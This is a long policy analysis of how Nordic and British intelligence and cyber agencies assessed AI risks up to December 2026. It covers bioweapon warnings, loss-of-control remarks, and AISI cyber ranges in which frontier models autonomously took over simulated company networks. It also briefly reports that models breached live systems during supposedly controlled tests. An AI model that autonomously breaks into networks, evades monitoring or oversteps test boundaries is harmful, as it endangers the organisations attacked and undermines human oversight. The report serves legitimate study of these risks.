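The gravest statement about AI in the three reports is in two short paragraphs of *Focus 2026*, where the Norwegian Intelligence Service writes that advanced biotechnology, combined with AI and large data sets, makes it possible to design new toxic substances and microorganisms with chosen characteristics. AI tools could produce recipes for poisons that standard analyses would not detect and that a buyer could order from commercial suppliers. States could also use AI to search genetic and health data for traits unique to their targets, possibly to make agents that harm some people and spare others. Food production could also be a target.

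The service presents all this as a possibility. It doesn't report that any state has tried it, or estimate how close anyone is. Someone with a recipe would still have to make the substance, keep it stable and spread it. The sentence about commercial suppliers is worrying because a supplier who didn't recognise what was being ordered would make the substance for the buyer.

The service is less clear about whom it has in mind. The passage follows one on Russia and China, which it believes can still produce such weapons, and it names state actors when it discusses genetic data. The chapter on terrorism describes lone attackers with simple weapons and doesn't mention chemical or biological agents. But a state with its own laboratories has little reason to buy from outside suppliers, so the warning about suppliers fits a small group better. NATO's scientists were more explicit about small groups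 in their 2025 report.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service doesn't mention AI-enabled weapons of this kind. Neither foreign service mentions artificial general intelligence or loss of control. PST doesn't discuss them in its chapter on hostile states or its section on Islamist extremism, which describe AI only as a tool that people use.

The way PST defines a threat helps to explain this omission. For PST, a threat is an intention that could lead to harm, held by an actor with the capability to cause it. Russia is therefore a threat, but a storm is not, because it has no intentions. An AI system that escapes its operators' control fits this definition badly, because the result may be unintended and a police service has no established way to assess a program's intentions. PST tells organisations to consider other kinds of adverse events, but leaves these out of its own assessment. The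 omission is therefore only weak evidence that its officers have considered loss of control and dismissed it.

### The United States in the Danish and Norwegian reports

The passage in the Danish outlook that drew the most notice was about the United States. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote that the country was using its economic and technological strength as instruments of power, "also against allies and partners". It cited threats of high tariffs and added that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. This concerned Denmark directly because the American government had shown a growing interest in Greenland.

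Thorsson (2025) reported in *Danish intelligence recasts U.S. as security challenge in ‘seismic shift’* that the service had for the first time openly framed the United States as a potential challenge to Danish interests and security. He quoted a Danish scholar, Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen, who called the change "almost a seismic shift".

Some readers overstated what the outlook said about the United States. *The Silk Gloves Are off and Europe Is in the Splits*, a commentary by Holm, described it as 64 pages documenting American threats to Denmark, but most of those pages are about Russia, China, the Arctic and terrorism. Holm also reported that the service's director, Thomas Ahrenkiel, still called the United States Denmark's closest ally and most important partner. That view is compatible with concern about the United States, because a small country that relies on a larger one for its defence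 has good reason to worry about what the larger one will ask in return.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service gives no example for the outlook's sentence on technological strength, such as a technology that Washington has withheld or threatened to withhold. It also doesn't discuss dependence on American AI models or cloud computing. It does observe that states have become more aware of which countries they depend on for technology, raw materials, energy and food. In a separate passage on foreign technology as a vulnerability, it warns that several countries give their security services access to digital products or control over them, but it names only China. Its larger worry about the United States is that doubt about whether American forces would defend Europe could make Russia more willing to test NATO.

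The Norwegian reports have even less on the subject. The Norwegian Intelligence Service discusses great powers that pursue their own interests and notes that Russia regards Europe's dependence on digital services as an opportunity for coercion. It doesn't mention that American companies provide many of those services. PST warns against Chinese equipment in critical infrastructure because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services.

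## What the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have said about AI

In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the subject of AI that escapes its operators' control, which the Danish and Norwegian foreign intelligence services did not mention in their later reports. Over the next fourteen months, he and the heads of MI6 and GCHQ spoke publicly about AI several times, and by December 2026 the head of MI6 was describing AI that improves itself as "imminent". MI5 also set up a centre to assess threats from AI. But the chiefs gave few details of actual cases, and their most serious statements were about things that had not happened.

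### Before October 2025

Heads of British intelligence services rarely speak in public. In *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address*, McCallum (2020) said he was doing so because MI5 needed to be more visible to find new partners and reach talented people. He also saw a danger that too much publicity about the work could encourage the people MI5 was trying to stop.

Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, treated AI safety mainly as a matter for diplomacy in *CYBERUK 2024* (Keast-Butler, 2024). She listed it with climate change and trade as a subject on which Britain wanted to engage with China, and she thought it mattered that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

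### McCallum's speech of October 2025

McCallum (2025) discussed AI near the end of his annual update, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He began with its misuse, saying that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He didn't name a plot, an election or an attack involving AI, and it is unclear from the word "try" whether AI had helped any of the terrorists.

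He said MI5 staff use AI to search large collections of images for the one that shows a gun, and to search suspects' messages for a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot.

McCallum then said that MI5 also had to consider the potential future dangers from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", that he was on the whole a tech optimist, and that he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering. He gave no example, date or probability.

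The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) made the work sound a little further along than McCallum had. It reported that British spies had begun work on tackling rogue AI, while McCallum had said that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI) to be "thinking deeply" about it. He added "We're on the case", which gives the newspaper's version some basis, but thinking about a risk usually involves much less work than tackling it.

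McCallum said that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. MI5 could therefore take an interest in a danger that involves no intention, which the Norwegian police security service's definition of a threat leaves out.

### MI6's first speech and the GCHQ lecture

Blaise Metreweli, who had been MI6's head of technology, gave her first speech as its chief two months later (Metreweli, 2025, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*). She said that AI, biotechnology and quantum computing were converging to create "science-fiction-like tools", and that discoveries that cure disease could also create weapons. She also spoke of some algorithms becoming "as powerful as states", a claim that is hard to check. She may have meant the companies that own the algorithms, because she went on to describe control over technology passing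 from states to corporations.

Her theme was human agency. She said that people's choices still shape the world and that MI6 would use AI to augment its officers' skills, not to replace them. She didn't discuss AI that escapes control. *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, a Cipher Brief article by a former CIA deputy director who had worked with her, praised the speech and argued that AI cannot decide what matters or assume responsibility for consequences. That argument is about who ought to decide, and it doesn't show that people could stop a system that acted against their decision.

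Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026. She called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity", the line that made headlines, and added that it also carries risks. The full lecture, in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), suggests she meant that nobody can halt the technology's spread. She did not claim that operators would be unable to switch off a particular system, and she asked people to "harness and secure" AI as it becomes more autonomous. She did not mention biological weapons.

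Her most definite claim was about cyber security. She said the latest frontier models were already "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society relies on every day. The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning about frontier models the following month.

GCHQ had also drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". Presumably AI agents would watch networks for intruders and respond within seconds, because an AI-run attack could come when no analyst is at work. Keast-Butler gave no completion date, cost or list of networks the system would protect.

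She didn't discuss one difficulty with the plan, which is that nobody can approve each step of a defence that works at machine speed. People would have to set the rules beforehand and check the results afterwards. If an agent mistook a hospital's traffic for an attack and cut it off, engineers might learn of the mistake from the hospital. Britain would have a good reason to accept less human supervision here, but doing so can also begin a passive loss of control.

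### McCallum's speech of October 2026

McCallum was much more worried by his next annual update, on 13 October 2026. According to the Indian news site Rediff, he said that after thirty years in MI5 he was "not easy to alarm", but that AI's risks to national security were as real as its benefits. He said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders.

McCallum was also firmer about terrorists than in 2025, when he had said only that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI. He now said MI5 had caught some of them seeking to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI had added "a new twist". The word "caught" implies that investigators found this in particular cases. Norway's police security service, by contrast, had written earlier in 2026 that chatbots "may" be used in planning attacks. McCallum still didn't say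 whether AI had made any plot more dangerous.

The misuse to which he gave the greatest weight was biological weapons, which he hadn't mentioned in the 2025 speech. He described it as "not yet realised". In answers to journalists, which LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes at length, he explained two ways it could come about:

- Terrorists with little skill could obtain dangerous knowledge if a model's guardrails, the restrictions meant to make it refuse such requests, did not work as intended. Many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since al-Qaeda's attacks of 2001, but have found them hard to get.
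- AI could generate pathogens that nobody has seen before.

Better guardrails on commercial models would help most with the first danger. They would help less with the second if the user were a state with its own model and laboratories. McCallum gave no probability for either danger, so his ranking shows which misuse he takes most seriously but not how soon he expects it.

McCallum then turned to risks from AI itself, "what those working in the field call the alignment problem". He said human history offers no experience of facing an actor that is "smarter than we are" and can out-think us. He added that the problem deserved the serious attention it was getting, including in MI5. This suggests he thinks such an AI could be built, though his remark about history does not predict one.

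In 2025 he spoke of systems that may evade control, and in 2026 of an actor that might be cleverer than its overseers, but in neither year did he point to a case in which an AI had defeated human oversight. One remark does suggest that something had changed inside MI5. He said its specialists, who study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years, were seeing those timeframes shrink as AI advanced. The remark appears in El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report based on Politico's coverage.

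### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5. Rediff reported that its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". Staff will study emerging trends and write "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with open information. They will help the government understand the different threats from AI and decide which matter most, and ministers will decide how to respond.

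MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and for threats from hostile states. According to El Balad, the new centre will draw on bodies including AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime.

One purpose is to stop government departments from causing confusion by issuing conflicting assessments. For example, the Ministry of Defence's June 2026 letter to staff left out loss of control, which the Government Office for Science included in its scenarios a month later. A shared assessment would give both the same starting point, but if the centre got something wrong, every department that relied on it would be wrong too.

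McCallum does not appear to have disclosed the centre's budget, its staff size or whether it will publish anything. Britain publishes a national threat level for terrorism, which it raised to "severe" in April 2026, meaning that an attack within six months is highly likely, according to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*. McCallum doesn't seem to have promised an equivalent for AI. It is also unclear whether AI companies will have to show the centre their unreleased models, or how much of its work will concern the alignment problem. MI5's century of experience in working out what people intend should help with terrorists, but the centre will probably depend on AISI for models that behave in ways nobody intended.

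### Metreweli's speech in Doha

Metreweli spoke at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026. Much of what she said about AI concerned cyber security. She said that defenders had been racing in recent weeks to patch AI-discovered vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them, and that the world should expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead".

Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that MI6 was also tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", where AI "might" speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or access to them. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) also lists attacks on vital infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the world economy among the risks. "Tracking" could mean that MI6 has found people working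 on such weapons, or that it has analysts looking for them. The word "might" suggests the spy chief was reporting a possibility.

She went furthest on control, saying that with "imminent recursive self-improvement" there must be mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control them". In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI without human involvement, and each new version can then build the next. If that happened quickly, a new version might arrive before people had finished testing the previous one.

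A year earlier Metreweli had treated human choice as the one constant in an uncertain age. In Doha she suggested that retaining "human sovereignty" depended on what people did next. She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions. GCHQ's machine-speed defence could meet that standard if the key decision is whether to switch the system on, but it would struggle to do so if each response to an attack is a key decision.

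Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) reports that Metreweli also blamed Russia for a fake transcript of a call between the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and President Macron of France. The incident is specific but is poor evidence about AI, because anyone can fake a transcript without it.

### Cases, assessments and possibilities

The table sorts the speakers' main claims into cases, assessments and possibilities. A case is something they said had happened. An assessment is a judgement about the present or a forecast. A possibility is something they said could happen, without indicating how likely it was.

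| Speech | Claim | Kind | Public detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5, October 2025 | Terrorists try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance | Case | No plot named |
| MI5, October 2025 | States use AI to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks | Case | No election or attack named |
| MI5, October 2025 | Autonomous AI may evade human control | Possibility | None |
| MI6, December 2025 | AI, biotechnology and quantum computing are changing conflict | Assessment | General examples, such as drones |
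| GCHQ, May 2026 | Frontier AI is rapidly finding flaws in widely used technology | Assessment | No product or flaw named |
| MI5, October 2026 | Terrorists sought AI's help with reconnaissance and attack methods | Case | No number or outcome |
| MI5, October 2026 | AI could help someone make existing or new biological weapons | Possibility | Two routes, neither yet seen |
| MI5, October 2026 | AI could out-think people | Possibility | None |
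| MI6, December 2026 | Defenders are racing to patch flaws that AI found | Case | "In recent weeks" |
| MI6, December 2026 | Broad cyber disruption is coming | Assessment | No date or probability |
| MI6, December 2026 | AI might speed up work on chemical, biological or autonomous weapons | Possibility | None |
| MI6, December 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is imminent | Assessment | No date or evidence |

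The cases the agency heads cite all involve familiar activities, such as hacking and planning attacks, while they describe mass death and loss of control as possibilities. Honest officials would speak this way if nobody had yet used AI to kill large numbers of people, but so would officials who wanted to alarm the public without saying anything that could turn out to be false.

Even the agency heads' assessments are less precise than an analyst's would be. In June 2026 the head of the NCSC said attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That judgement includes a probability and a date, so it can be checked in 2028, whereas "imminent" sets no date by which a prediction can be judged wrong.

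### Real assessments or a campaign?

The speeches can be read as evidence of what the services have concluded, or as attempts by the chiefs to get businesses to act, win funding and influence public debate.

The chiefs have been open about the first of these aims. Keast-Butler said GCHQ needed businesses to take "immediate action" and wanted everyone to make cyber security ten times more urgent, though she admitted that the message might sound familiar. Metreweli asked states, companies and individuals to follow their national cyber security guidance, and McCallum called for a "whole-of-society effort". A speaker who wants people to act has a reason to choose the more frightening of two accurate descriptions, though that doesn't make the warning false.

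There is less evidence about budgets. *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024) quotes McCallum on MI5's "finite" resources and the "uncomfortable choices" that hostile states had forced on it. By October 2026 he was saying that MI5 put more resources into state threats than at any time in the Cold War. A service under that much pressure would benefit from persuading ministers that it had another large task. But the transcripts of the speeches from October 2025 to May 2026 contain no request for money, and McCallum said AI already made his teams more efficient.

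Metreweli's speech in Doha looks most like part of a campaign. Five days earlier, Burnham had told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wanted the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" that November. Metreweli promoted the same plan for a global agreement, so she was supporting the prime minister's policy as well as speaking as the head of an intelligence service.

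Sceptics have also made more general complaints. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing newspaper Morning Star, argued that people should be doubly suspicious when unelected officials make politically charged speeches, because audiences often accept as neutral what they would call partisan if a politician said it. It added that McCallum's evidence for his claims about Russia and Iran was, "of course", too sensitive to share. A commentary on Metreweli's appointment from Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, observed that each generation since 1945 has thought its world more dangerous than the last. Metreweli, Keast-Butler and McCallum have all made some version of that claim about the present.

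However, McCallum has passed up easy chances to exaggerate. Two days before his 2026 speech, Burnham said that Russia had interfered in the 2016 Brexit referendum. When journalists asked McCallum about this, he agreed that Russian media had pushed hard at the time and that trolls and bots had been active, but he called Russia's online trolling comparatively unimpressive, NDTV reported. He had said in the speech that the trolls "aren't geniuses" and gain a foothold only if the public gives them one, according to Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats*. In 2025 he also described Russian attempts to stir up violence and division online as largely unsuccessful.

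This caution also suits MI5, since Russia would enjoy being thought powerful. Still, McCallum seems to have ranked the dangers carefully. He said that AI can tailor propaganda to an individual, but he made biological weapons the greater worry. If he had only wanted to frighten people about AI, he could have warned that it was about to make those trolls far more capable.

The new centre also supports the first reading because, unlike a speech, it takes up staff whom MI5 could otherwise use to counter Russian sabotage. The strength of this evidence depends on the centre's size, which McCallum hasn't revealed.

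The two readings are compatible for most of the claims, but the chiefs are better placed to know about some subjects than others. Their statements on terrorists come from MI5's own investigations, and nobody outside the agency has better information. Their statements on cyberattacks match what other countries' agencies have published. They have less of an advantage in judging how fast AI will advance. Spies are good at finding out what adversaries hide, but the companies that build American models and AISI, which tests them, have the best evidence about those models. Burnham told MPs that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

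The three chiefs' agreement about this does not amount to three independent assessments. Keast-Butler said in her lecture that the services pool their insights and see the world in similar ways. She also mentioned GCHQ's new partnerships with frontier AI laboratories, and Metreweli told her audience in Doha, "we're with the labs". Those partnerships probably let the services see new models early, but they may also expose them to the forecasts of companies that profit when people expect rapid progress. MI6 intelligence on how close a Chinese laboratory was to self-improving AI would give Metreweli a source of her own, but the reports of her speech don't mention any.

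## Technical tests and cyber agencies' warnings about frontier models

The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ gave little public evidence for their warnings about AI, but other British bodies have published a good deal about its use in cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. The same day the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public arm, told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date; one of the NCSC's own main assessments of AI dates from May 2025.

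### What the NCSC expected in 2025

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. It judged that attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to improve their existing methods, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. These methods included studying victims, looking for software flaws, writing malicious software and tricking people into giving access. The report considered it "highly likely" that this would increase the volume and impact of attacks by 2027.

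British intelligence analysts share a scale on which "realistic possibility" means a probability of about 40–50%, "highly likely" means about 80–90%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more. This makes the NCSC's forecasts easier to check than the Norwegian services' statements that AI "may" or "could" do something.

City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, saw a "realistic possibility", meaning a slightly less than even chance, that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years. The NCSC also noted that attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and thought AI could cut this to hours.

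Both judgements now look too cautious. By June 2026 Canada's cyber centre reported that defenders had only hours in some cases. In November the NCSC called it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, would use AI-powered malware to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC's estimate clearly went up, though the two forecasts concern different events and so don't show exactly how far.

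The main idea of the 2025 assessment has held up better. In its annual review for 2026, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC still expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but thought it unlikely to change their goals much. The NCSC has also issued a new assessment with projections to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026).

### How AISI measures what a model can do

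Testers can measure a model's cyber capability by the length of the tasks it can finish. They estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then find the length at which the model succeeds in a set share of attempts, such as 80%. If that length is three hours, the model completes about four in five of the tasks that would take an expert three hours. This method puts old and new models on a single scale, but the result depends on the estimates of human time, and the method stops working once a model can do nearly every task in the set.

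AISI also tests models on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, which cover skills such as taking apart unfamiliar software and breaking weak encryption. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The same companies' slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, scored about 50%.

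AISI also runs cyber ranges, because a model that can perform individual hacking tasks may still be unable to combine them into a full attack. AISI specialists build a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses, starting at the point where an attacker has first gained access. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network.

Over 32 steps, small differences in reliability at each step produce large differences in how often a model finishes. If the steps were independent, a model with a 96% chance of completing each one would finish all 32 about 27% of the time, and a model with a 98% chance would do so about 52% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but it helps explain how models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within months.

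| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5, first report | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
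| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for Mythos and GPT-5.5's second score come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much too wide to be due to chance, but twelve successes in twelve attempts still show only that the true rate is probably above about 74%.

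### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted the weaknesses that made an attack possible. After Mythos solved it in April 2026, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Its builders left no deliberate way in. It has separate zones for the company's offices, system managers and researchers, along with protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators.

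The models received network access and one objective, to gain administrative control of the research zone. They had no further instructions and had to find the network's weaknesses themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". AISI staff also saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done in the earlier ranges.

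AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. The NCSC's caution in 2025 is easier to forgive given how surprised the people who built the test were, even after seeing earlier models up close.

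The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover the use of the model but exclude the cost of getting into a real company's network.

### What the simulation left out

The biggest omission is a human security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to throw them out. At the median speed, a real team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had earlier pointed out that its ranges also lack "alert penalties", so setting off alarms doesn't count against a model.

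*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, provides some separate evidence on this point. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's individual tasks on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate at evasion was 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. If that holds in real networks, these models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network, because the two organisations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened".

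Several other conditions made the task easier than AISI had intended or easier than it would be elsewhere:

- OpenAI's models ran without the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from helping with cyberattacks.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had planned, though they still had no passwords.
- AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation.
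- The systems lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other features of the test could make the results too low. AISI did not give the models the best possible supporting tools, an unlimited budget or a human expert to guide them. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The range also had no cloud services, old equipment or employees who click on bad links, all of which most real companies have. Some of these would have confused the models, and others would have given them an easier way in.

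AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is good evidence that a model can get through a competently designed network on its own when nobody tries to stop it, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a bank whose security analysts monitor its network day and night.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

Six officials signed Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June, five months before the Zero Energy results came out:

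- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre;
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security;
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre;
- Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC;
- Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks;
- David Imbordino, head of cyber security at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

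They wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would fundamentally change attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This became the best-known line, but it is hard to check because the six didn't say who anticipated the models' progress or what would have to happen for the change to be complete.

The agencies asked company boards and senior executives to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, deal with equipment that its makers no longer support, restrict who can get into important systems, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that "these actions are not new". They also wanted organisations to use AI in their own defence, for instance to find flaws earlier or notice unusual behaviour on a network. They did not ask AI developers to test their models or delay releasing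 them.

The six agencies named no model, test or incident to support any of this, and used no probability terms. They wrote that adversaries were "already using AI to move faster" but gave no example. Busy executives may not have wanted such detail, but without it the statement's authority rests almost entirely on who signed it, including two American agencies. The NSA also published the text under its own name as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

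Other official texts show more of what the agencies had seen. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, names Claude Mythos Preview, which Canada's cyber centre also singles out, and relays Anthropic's claims about the model. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), the NCSC said it was using frontier models itself to understand the risks, and Robinson told organisations to prepare for a significant rise in vulnerabilities and incidents.

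The UK's technology department (DSIT) and NCSC published *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) ten days before the Five Eyes joint statement. The paper credits Mythos and GPT-5.5 with a "step-change" in cyber capabilities, citing AISI's tests. It cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions, and describes work to try the models in the government's own cyber defence. The Five Eyes statement does not include that caution.

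### The NCSC's warning of December 2026

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is a blog post by Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer. The Zero Energy results prompted the post. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautioned that the results did not prove AI could already be relied on to break into any well-defended organisation. They also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

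Haigh thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, especially at organisations that don't meet the government's basic security standards. AISI's test did not cover real networks, but the NCSC has a good basis for this judgement because its staff see how organisations actually protect themselves. Haigh noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones.

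His advice overlaps with the Five Eyes list but is stricter. He says organisations should fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and monitor their systems continuously. They should take old internet-facing systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them, and until then assume somebody may already have broken in. They should also be able to isolate a compromised system and keep essential services running while they restore it.

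Haigh expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber abilities at some point in 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the leading models by four to six months. One of the test's caveats would then be much less reassuring, because OpenAI can put safeguards on its own service and monitor how customers use it, but it cannot do either for an open model on a criminal's computer.

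The forecast could still be wrong. AISI's earlier work put open models' lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025, so they have been catching up. But AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the jump to Astra came after those.

### From test to warning to policy

The NCSC's December warning is clearly linked to AISI's test, because the NCSC helped design the range, AISI ran the models through it, and both published on the same day. The warning is therefore not a second, independent finding. For the Five Eyes statement, the link is only probable. One signatory had publicly cited AISI's tests shortly before, but the other agencies may have relied on the companies' claims, secret intelligence or their own use of the models.

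The link to policy is even weaker. In November 2026 John Healey, who had moved from defence secretary to chancellor, promised £60 million to start work on a National Cyber Shield, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. A new centre to deal with vulnerabilities is to get another £70 million. Under the NCSC's idea for the shield, some AI agents would look for weaknesses in British systems while others would defend them in real time. AISI's earlier results probably strengthened the case for this, but the money came before the Zero Energy results, so it can't have been a response to them.

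In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of Immersive welcomed the idea of the shield but asked whether anyone would fix the flaws the agents found, or whether the findings would "disappear into the abyss". Immersive sells cyber security training, so he has a reason to favour the shield, which makes his reservation more credible.

### Why the agencies agreed on cyber first

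As of December 2026, the Five Eyes countries do not appear to have published a comparable joint warning on AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control. The agencies haven't explained why, but several reasons seem likely.

Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones. AISI can let a model attack a fake company without hurting anybody, but nobody can let a model help make a pathogen and then release it to see what happens. AISI does study other dangers. Its security chief, Ben Dewar-Powell, listed chemical and biological threats and autonomous systems alongside cyber as its priorities in 2025, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. But its results on biology, such as model answers at the level of an expert with a doctorate, are several steps away from a weapon.

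Cyber agencies can also compare the tests with real incidents. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The five countries already had agencies responsible for issuing this kind of advice, and those agencies were used to issuing it jointly.

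The agreement was also easy to reach because the signatories told companies to do sooner what they should have been doing anyway, and no government had to restrict its armed forces or its AI industry. A joint statement on loss of control would be much harder for the US government to sign because it would have to address the companies that build the models, and most of those companies are American.

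Nearly all the cyber warnings are about people who use AI to attack. Yet *AI models breach live systems in cybersecurity tests* (Salivio, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be controlled. The Five Eyes signatories wrote their statement before those disclosures, but an agency that looks only for the people behind an attack may be slow to recognise another break-in by a model.

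### Do basic failings matter more?

Many security specialists would rather discuss basic security, such as passwords, than frontier models. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in familiar ways, through an application open to the internet, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote access service. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell told ITPro he found it frustrating that default passwords and exposed systems were still part of the conversation. On this view, an organisation that focuses on Astra will neglect the basic weaknesses that ordinary criminals exploit.

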